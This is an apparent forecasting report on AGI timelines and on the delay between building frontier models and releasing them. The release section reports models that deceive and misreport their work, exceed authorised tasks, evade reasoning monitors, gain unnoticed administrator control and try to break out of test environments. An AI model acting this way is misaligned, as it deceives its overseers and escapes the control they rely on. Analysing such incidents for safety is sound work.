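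The same figures give a rough estimate of the chance Erdil would put on full automation before 2032. If the probability between the start of 2029 and his median is spread evenly over those years, the chance is about 20% to 28%, depending on whether he puts the chance before 2029 at 10% or 20%. So even the forecast with the latest date in the table implies at least a 20% chance that the claim about 2032 is wrong.

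#### What the evidence from Anthropic settles

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research but much weaker evidence for an explosion. Reaching 20 times the old speed would take another 3.4 doublings. Anthropic was also adding computing power throughout, whereas Erdil asks what happens when computing power is fixed.

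People still direct the work. METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express reports that employees who used the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure of a few months earlier. Those estimates come from informal polls and interviews and describe the latest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that much of the individual speedup does not lead to better models, as Erdil would expect. Kokotajlo can point to the trend, since METR sees signs that AI will soon contribute more without human help.

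#### Can AI learn research as it learned mathematics?

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, so it matters a lot whether a computer can also check AI research. Patel thinks it can. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that somebody first has to define a measure of progress that a model can't cheat on, and that defining it is most of the work of making AGI.

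Patel replies that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods invented for one purpose have also proved useful for others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to translate text, and developers trained the first reasoning models on school mathematics. Patel and a Princeton student also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Data improved mostly because developers filtered it and generated more, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

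This answer is good on training methods but less convincing on jobs. No quick test shows whether an AI system has run a project well for a year. If all the measures Patel lists improved but the ability to run long projects didn't, research could speed up greatly and AI systems could still fail at much office work.

Progress by the end of 2027 will provide some evidence about whose forecasts are more accurate. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that AI research will be fully automated by then.

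Suppose you initially think the two men are equally likely to be right, and Kokotajlo's view gives full automation of AI research a 55% chance in 2027 while Erdil's gives it 10%. (The second figure is invented.) If it happens that year, your confidence in Kokotajlo's view should rise to about 85%. If it doesn't, your confidence should fall only to about 33%, because his view gave a 45% chance of that outcome.

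### What AI still lacks

People who give early dates for AGI accept many of the limitations that others usually cite to argue for later dates. Patel says that AI is worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. Hassabis thinks several problems remain unsolved and gives a date of 2028 or 2029. To argue for a late date, someone also has to give a reason to think these gaps will take a long time to close.

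#### Learning and memory

Patel has argued for a year and a half that AI's productivity is limited by its inability to learn on the job. New employees are often of little use for the first few weeks and become valuable as they learn how their workplace operates. Today's models don't update their underlying knowledge when given new information, and Hassabis adds that they can lose track of information in long tasks. If most workers are worth employing because they learn on the job, greater intelligence will not make up for the lack of that ability.

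Better software around the model can help, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, but learning a small game is much easier than learning a job. Kokotajlo thinks weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away" once AI research is automated. He may be right, but his date for AGI therefore depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

#### Reliability

An assistant that gets one task in five wrong saves little time if nobody can tell beforehand which one, because somebody has to check all five. This argument has held up better in 2026 than the others. OpenAI's agents now complete far more of the long research tasks they attempt, but the length of task they complete 80% of the time has hardly grown. Hassabis also counts consistency among the things AGI still needs.

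#### The physical world

LeCun has long argued that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about how objects and people behave to plan sensibly in the real world. If he is right, the weakness would affect some desk jobs as well as robots, since managing a building site from a desk also takes such understanding. Progress in mathematics is only weak evidence against his view. Erdil's prediction about laundry would be partial evidence against it if it came true, although folding clothes is a simple task. If a definition of AGI excludes physical work, LeCun's argument matters only to the extent that office work depends on the same understanding.

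#### Work that resists automation

80,000 Hours contrasts diagnosing a patient, which AI can already do well, with guiding the patient through six months of treatment and adapting as their needs change. On this view, scaling has brought serious gains only on clear tasks with results that people can check quickly. Patel makes a similar point about coding. He puts information technology at 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding tasks at a small fraction of that.

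80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that neither markets nor governments were behaving as if AGI were near. That is less true of governments now. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, and other members of Congress have called for a pause. But politicians are largely responding to what researchers tell them, so their alarm adds little evidence that AGI is near.

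#### New problems

The boldest argument is that language models can't really deal with anything new. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has argued that the current approach to AI has a fatal flaw and that finding ideas to replace it may take time. His second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The best AI systems scored about 3% in May 2025 and more than 90% by July 2026.

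AI improved just as quickly at mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. By September the best score was 94%.

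These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't solve unfamiliar problems. They are much weaker evidence about the other gaps, because each puzzle or proof has a definite answer and requires no knowledge of a particular workplace. Forecasters who expected AGI to be late because AI could not reason should have moved their dates much earlier, while those worried about reliability or learning on the job had less reason to change theirs.

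### Can anyone rule out AGI by 2032?

Bouchard is more sceptical than anyone in the table and puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard's strict definition requires AGI to match people at learning from few examples, reliability, adapting to new situations and having original ideas. If people get a task right 99.999% of the time, AGI must too.

Bouchard wrote in October 2025, and several of the supporting claims can now be checked.

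| Bouchard's claim | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models have produced no new scientific discovery or theoretical insight | OpenAI has proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which still awaits formal validation, and claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems |
| A video game that a model has never seen will defeat it | Astra solved most or nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
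| AI agents will not improve quickly | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours in October 2026, up from 13% in March |
| Language models are a disappointment economically | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, but AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment |
| AI needs far more examples than people do | Still true |
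| A successor to language models would almost certainly need more than seven years | Unknown |

The result on open problems matters most. Bouchard, following Chollet, argued that companies fix weaknesses in their models by paying people to write new training examples, so better scores don't necessarily mean more intelligence. Companies can't do this for open problems, because nobody knows the answers to put in the examples.

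The strict definition makes the argument somewhat harder to refute, since no current system is close to learning from as few examples as a person does. But a system might do most office work without meeting that definition, because it could make up for slow learning by training on almost everything ever written.

The last claim in the table matters most, because Bouchard thinks language models will never become AGI and something else must replace them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that in 2018 the approach behind today's language models amounted to a paper or two. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and the models were solving olympiad problems. Anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. Byrnes thinks the next approach could develop even faster because researchers now have more computing power and better tools.

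Bouchard answered that seven years of language models had not led to AGI, so the example shows only that a lot can happen in seven years. On the same page, titotal added that many of today's tools suit only today's methods. Both points are fair, and they support "probably not", but they don't support a chance below one in a thousand. To put the chance that low, Bouchard needs to be almost certain that no new approach will mature by 2032, and the one recent example of a new approach makes that hard to justify.

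Bouchard's own figures also undermine the estimate. Bouchard is a little over 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1%, which leaves up to 5% for being wrong about that. Suppose that the true chance in that case is 20%. The overall chance is then at most

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%,

or more than ten times the stated limit. Even the cautious experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply 7% to 10%, though for an easier kind of AGI. Bouchard gives good reasons to doubt an early date, especially under a strict definition, but not to rule one out.

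### Do incentives explain the dates?

Company leaders have a reason to promise AGI soon, because investors pay for data centres in the hope of large returns. ETV Bharat notes that METR studied Anthropic's progress while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That motive is respectable, but it is still a reason to discount his date a little.

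Todd compared company leaders' predictions with the 18 months that followed and found them only slightly too optimistic. What they said would take six months took between six and 18. If the same correction, a factor of one to three, applies over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years become two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. That range includes dates before and after 2032. Todd's rule comes from short-term predictions, though, and nobody knows whether it holds for AGI.

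Sceptics have interests at stake too. Marcus has criticised the AI industry for so many years that an early date would somewhat damage his credibility. He called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Todd recalls that Marcus also called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy", though it largely anticipated this year's progress in mathematics. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors lose faith in them. Kokotajlo owes much of his fame to a scenario set in 2027, although he has publicly moved his dates both later and earlier.

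Selection may influence these dates more than money does. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company or make a career of forecasting, and they then work among colleagues who agree with them. But working in the field doesn't determine what someone believes. In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was three decades away while they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his date for AGI is more than ten years later than its chief executive's.

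Incentives are even worse at explaining why people change their estimates. According to FutureSearch, Amodei pushed his date back in 2025, even though he had investors to attract throughout the year. Metaculus users, who have no shares to sell, also moved to later dates. Several of the people with the earliest dates, including Christiano, want companies to slow down or pause, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise money.

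Insiders may also give earlier dates because they have seen more. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the companies, expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, while Anthropic put its own acceleration at 1.5 times or more. Like Greenblatt, METR had not expected much acceleration, but it later arrived at 1.9, which is closer to Anthropic's claim than to Greenblatt's estimate. But the evidence that impressed METR most is largely secret, and METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, so even a forecaster who saw all of it might not change their date.

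## How long could pass between building AGI and releasing it widely?

AI companies put their strongest new models on sale quickly in 2026. Google took thirteen days to extend Gemini 4 Argon from a few vetted partners to any paying customer. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after it warned the public of the model's hacking ability. When a company held a model back altogether, customers got a successor within about three months. If AGI followed the same pattern, a system built before the last few months of 2031 would be widely released before 2032. A delay of a year or two would probably require a new law, an agreement between companies or a system that kept failing its safety tests.

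### Which stage each estimate refers to

Sarma and colleagues' three stages treat everything before wide use as one step. The models of 2026 show why it helps to separate five:

1. Built. The system exists and has the ability in question.
2. Used inside the company. Staff use it for their own work, including research on its successor.
3. Offered to selected partners. The company chooses who gets access, often security firms or government agencies.
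4. Open to the public. Anyone who pays can use it, which is enough for wide release.
5. Adopted across the economy. Enough businesses use it to change output, prices or jobs.

| Estimate | What has to happen | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines could do every task, or every occupation | Built |
| FutureSearch's chart | AI could do most cognitive labour | Built |
| Cybernews poll | AGI exists | Built |
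| Metaculus | Someone devises, tests and publicly announces the system | Built, plus an announcement |
| AI Futures Project | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Built |
| OpenAI's target of March 2028 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | Built, for use inside the company |
| METR's time horizons | A company lets METR test a model | Usually offered to partners or open to the public |
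| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | A commercial system meets the definition, and most of the panel agrees | Open to the public, or perhaps only to partners |
| Profits of $100 billion, or growth of 10% a year | Customers pay for the system and use it on a large scale | Adopted |

Most of these estimates are for when AGI will be built, so anyone using them to predict wide release has to add time for the delay between the two. The Metaculus estimate includes very little of that delay, because a company can announce a system it doesn't intend to sell. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem from an unreleased model.

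A system that only fifty vetted banks could buy would arguably meet the Forecasting Research Institute's condition that it be "commercially available", even though the public couldn't use it.

### Four models, four release histories

The table starts from the date by which outsiders knew that a model existed. The companies knew earlier, so the true intervals are longer.

| Model | Known to exist | Selected partners | Any paying customer | Interval |
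|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | A successor, probably in June | About three months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 3 September | From 4 September | About four weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Never | A successor, in November | Nearly two months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

METR evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and on 1 September it released Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 went on sale when its system card was published, as is usual, the public got a next-generation model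 about three months after METR tested Mythos Preview.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's evaluations of Astra in early August showed a large improvement in hacking. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety rules, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

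According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company did not allow internal use of a version of Astra until that version had passed a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its limits. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans started getting Astra the next day, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reported that subscribers on the $20 plan followed within days.

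An OpenAI spokesperson said the pause after the attack on Hugging Face and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the attack, so the finished model probably did not wait much more than a month for release.

Users of the free plan waited longer. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* lists them as excluded, along with users of the cheap Go plan. In the previous generation, OpenAI never gave free users the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but offered them a lighter model about a month later. If "widely released" means free for everyone, the estimated delay should therefore be at least a month longer, and the public may only ever get a weaker model than the flagship.

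Astra's strongest hacking functions are still available only to partners. At launch, only a small group of testers had them, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. On 5 November OpenAI introduced a separate security model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which is also restricted to defenders who join an access programme. Nine weeks after Astra's launch, ordinary subscribers still could not use OpenAI's best cyber abilities.

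The Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including security research. A company could build a system that meets this definition but sell the public a version that refuses to do security research. Whether that counted as releasing AGI would depend on how literally the panel took "every".

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

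In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of a release it had cancelled nearly two months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited at most eight weeks after the planned October launch.

A high risk rating has so far meant extra safeguards and a few weeks of work for OpenAI, but has not stopped a release. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity and is the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened its filters, and still sold the model to subscribers and developers.

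#### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September for selected cybersecurity partners. It gave no date for a public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* reports that Google released it publicly on 13 October. Developers, businesses and subscribers to two paid plans got access. Free users did not, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

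The shortest interval in the table, thirteen days, is the least informative. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, so the internal stage had begun some time earlier. Like OpenAI, Google has reserved a version with specialised security abilities for vetted defenders. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google told customers in September that it no longer planned to release another model, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

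GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Pro never reached customers, and the first system to qualify as AGI might not either. But the claim about 2032 depends on when the public can use any AGI, so a successor released two months later would also count.

### What could make the gap longer

#### Safety tests

The release of a model that fails a test has to wait until somebody fixes the problem, and nobody can predict how long that will take. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time. Astra, a later model, never did, but the version after it behaved worse. If alignment doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next, a company could have to hold back a very capable system for much longer than two months.

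Testing is also getting harder. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. A company might reasonably want much stronger evidence before releasing AGI, and the methods for producing it may not exist yet.

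#### Security

A company with a dangerous model has to prevent its theft and also keep it from compromising the company's own systems. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. In an August update, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until it could move them to more secure environments.

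According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. Security work like this delays internal use as much as release, because a model that can break out of a test environment is a risk even before it is released.

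#### Law

No American official had to approve Astra. It went through a voluntary White House review, and Altman told reporters that officials had asked for no changes to the company's safety measures. A compulsory review could add months, and the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed would stop some systems altogether. But a law has to pass first, and the current administration opposes slowing AI down.

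#### Scarce computing power

A company can sell a model without having enough chips to serve everyone who wants it. According to Engadget, OpenAI estimates that a subscriber on the $20 plan can send between five and 45 Astra messages every five hours, depending on how demanding the messages are. The low end is one message an hour. A single message can start a long piece of work, so subscribers may get more done than the limit suggests, but nobody could run a department on this plan. Safety monitoring also takes computing power, a significant amount according to OpenAI, which now monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for customers.

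An early AGI would probably need even more computing power per task. The company might then charge a very high price or strictly ration access. Either would meet the definition of wide release used here, though most people would notice little change.

#### Keeping the best system for research

If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best system has a reason not to share it. Google says teams using Argon submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents and had to reverse almost a third fewer changes. A company's best system is often not the one it sells, as with OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model and the internal model that Anthropic's employees rate highly.

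However, a company can sell a system and keep using it. Withholding it has only two benefits: the company keeps the chips that customers would use, and rivals can't study the system. Those chips could become very valuable if using them for research produced a better system within months. For now, delay is expensive. Anthropic was taking in about $5.4 billion a month in the summer. If a new flagship would add 20% to that (an invented figure), each month of delay would lose the company over a billion dollars in revenue.

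### What makes it shorter

Competition has kept the gap short so far. Google released Argon after months of trailing OpenAI and Anthropic, at an introductory price one fifth of what developers paid for Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% below the old Astra's price, days before Anthropic was due to go public. OpenAI was itself raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position would find it hard to explain to investors why it had built AGI but not released it.

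Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed models, which limits how long one company can keep an ability to itself. If a company built AGI in January 2031 and never released it, someone else would publish an equivalent by about May if the lag stayed the same, or by about September if it doubled to eight months. Both dates are before 2032.

But this limit may be weaker than it looks. People measure the lag mainly on benchmarks, where developers can train towards known tests, so open models may be further behind at real work. They also measure it against public models, which open-weight developers learn from, for instance by training on their answers. Those developers can't do that with a system that never leaves the company. Finally, the groups that publish open models could decide that AGI is too dangerous or too valuable to give away,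 or their governments could block its release.

### Pauses, and the call for an extra year or two

A pause in training delays the building of AGI, while a hold on release delays only the later stages. The training pauses in 2026 were short. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face attack and restarted it on 28 August, less than six weeks after learning of its agents' role in the attack on 20 July. After another model gained limited internet access in September, the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses total about seven weeks. Even if each day of pause had delayed the next model by a day, it would take more than seven years of pauses at this rate to delay progress by one year.

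In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a much longer delay, a slowdown that would give the world "an extra year or two". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to using the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators only observe, so this step does not slow development by itself. The delay would have to come from coordination, because no company is likely to hold back for a year unless its rivals do too.

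The American government has refused to impose a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in late September, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), that the president had rejected the idea. Without government backing, an agreement between competitors is fragile, and the companies have shown little sign of one since then. Within ten weeks of Amodei's essay, Google had released Argon, and OpenAI had resumed training and was releasing new models again. A slowdown is still possible, especially after a serious accident, but a forecaster should treat it as only one of several scenarios.

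### How a delay moves a forecast past 2032

If a company builds AGI in mid-2030, the public would get it that summer after a one-month gap or in mid-2031 after a one-year gap. A two-year gap would delay the release to mid-2032, after the cutoff. If the company builds AGI in mid-2031, a one-year gap would be enough to miss the cutoff. If AGI is built on Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029, it would be released before 2032 even after a two-year gap.

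A delay between building AGI and releasing it changes a forecast less than people might expect if the forecast spreads its probability over many years. The invented forecaster from the start of this report gave AGI a 34% chance of existing by the end of 2029, 43% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2031. If release always comes exactly one year later, only a system built by the end of 2030 can be out before 2032, so the chance of wide release by then is 43% rather than 50%.

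| Gap between building and release | Chance of release before 2032 | Median date of release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Start of 2032 |
| One month | 49% | February 2032 |
| Three months | 48% | April 2032 |
| One year | 43% | Start of 2033 |
| Two years | 34% | Start of 2034 |

A gap between building AGI and releasing it delays the median release date, which a headline would report, by the full length of the gap. A one-year gap lowers the chance of release before 2032 by only 7 percentage points, the probability the forecaster had given to AGI being built in 2031. A two-year gap lowers it by 16 points, the probability for 2030 and 2031 combined, and still leaves a one in three chance.

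Nobody knows the gap in advance, so a careful forecaster would average over several. With an 80% chance of one month and a 20% chance of two years, the result is

0.8 × 49% + 0.2 × 34% = 46%.

How much delay to add to a forecast also depends on what the forecast already includes. The AI Futures Project's dates don't include a deliberate slowdown, so a reader who expects one would need to add it. Metaculus forecasters have presumably already allowed for regulation and pauses, so adding another year or two to their median would count the same delay twice.

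### After release, adoption

Businesses take much longer to change than an AI company takes to open a model to subscribers. Even after Astra's release, employees of a large customer could use it only if their administrators allowed it. OpenAI warned that the new safety checks might stop legitimate tasks, particularly when an agent runs for a long time, as it would if a firm used it to replace work.

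The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share using it rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about March 2031. If the share instead kept growing by the same proportion, 22% every eight months, it would reach half in spring 2029.

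A firm where one person drafts emails with ChatGPT can also say it uses AI, even though it hasn't reorganised its business around it. AGI might spread faster than today's tools because it could do more of the installation itself and, if it worked like a competent employee, would require less redesign of the work around it. But firms would still have to deal with contracts, regulators and staff. If AGI went on sale in mid-2031, it could satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's panel within months, but growth of 10% a year, which is Nadella's test, might not show up in the statistics until well into the 2030s.

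## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Every AGI forecast that has failed so far predicted AGI too early, starting with those of the 1950s and 1960s. Since 2022, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on particular tests. Neither record shows whether today's AGI forecasts are too early or too late. A forecast that is too late can't be proven wrong until AGI arrives, and nobody has shown that people who predict test scores well can also predict when AGI will arrive.

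### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, warns against reading this sentence out of context. Simon went on to list jobs in which he expected people to keep their greatest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face, so he may not have meant AGI in today's sense. However his forecast is read, the machines of 1980 fell far short of it. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

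In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion and guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years, and that range has passed too.

Another famous forecast may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and his denial is believable because Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article, such as Alan Turing's first name being given as "Ronald".

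The wider field was more cautious than its most quoted members. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% said human-level AI would take more than 50 years, the most common answer. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, judges that these experts did "pretty well". That is a little generous, because nearly three in five expected human-level AI within 50 years, and it had not arrived by 2022.

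More recent failed forecasts have come from people at AI companies. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Victor Taelin was willing to bet heavily that his own small company would have AGI by the end of 2025. His forecast failed even by his own narrow definition of AGI, which required only a program that could prove theorems as well as he does. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, though OpenAI used a different model to propose a solution to one of the problems about nine months after his deadline.

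### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often dismiss AGI forecasts by saying that AI has always been about twenty years away. They usually cite Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

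They counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert dates, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the non-expert dates (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at dating AI, and that current forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. (They also tested the joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so they rejected it.)

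Both conclusions have since been questioned. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reported that the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how forecasters had reached their dates, for instance by intuition or from a model, not whether they were experts. As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

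Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual field. AGI researchers placed 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's dates were more than 75 years away. The data are sparse, but they suggest that predicted dates differ considerably with the forecaster's background, which is nearly the opposite of the original finding.

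AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. If equal numbers of people in 1990 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, the first two groups would have failed by 2012, while the third would still have had eight years left. The failed predictions would average 15 years and the full set 20, even though all three groups would turn out to be wrong. Failed predictions are shorter than the rest because short ones fail first, so comparing the two reveals little about current forecasts.

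Forecasters have a moderate tendency to name dates 10 to 25 years away. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked ahead by similar distances, which is a bad sign, since people who were learning from events should have changed their answers. But only a third of the dates fell in one ten-year window, so forecasters don't always put AGI the same distance away. Anyone who made such a prediction in 2012, when the study came out, was naming a year between 2022 and 2037, and most of that period is still ahead.

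According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who make public statements about AI give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The forecasters quoted in headlines are therefore probably not typical of their colleagues.

### Milestones that came sooner than expected

AGI hasn't arrived, but AI can now do many narrower tasks, and forecasts about those allow a fairer test of accuracy. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), by Scott Alexander, who later co-authored *AI 2027*, compares the median answers with what had happened by June 2023. The first four rows below use his grading.

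| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
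| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

The last row is a judgment call. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of their own predictions, reports that AI agents have settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Some mathematicians may not consider these results important enough for a top journal. If the results are important enough, the 2016 respondents' forecast was forty years too late.

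The 2016 survey did well overall. Alexander counted six tasks that came earlier than the median date and six that came later or were overdue. The 2022 survey did badly, with nine tasks coming earlier than the median date and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

Some of the error came from not knowing the current state of AI. When researchers answered the survey in 2022, AI had already solved poker and simple Python, yet they predicted that both were years away. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. But that wouldn't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which they expected to take between four and ten years. By Alexander's account, ChatGPT could do all five when it came out three months after the survey closed.

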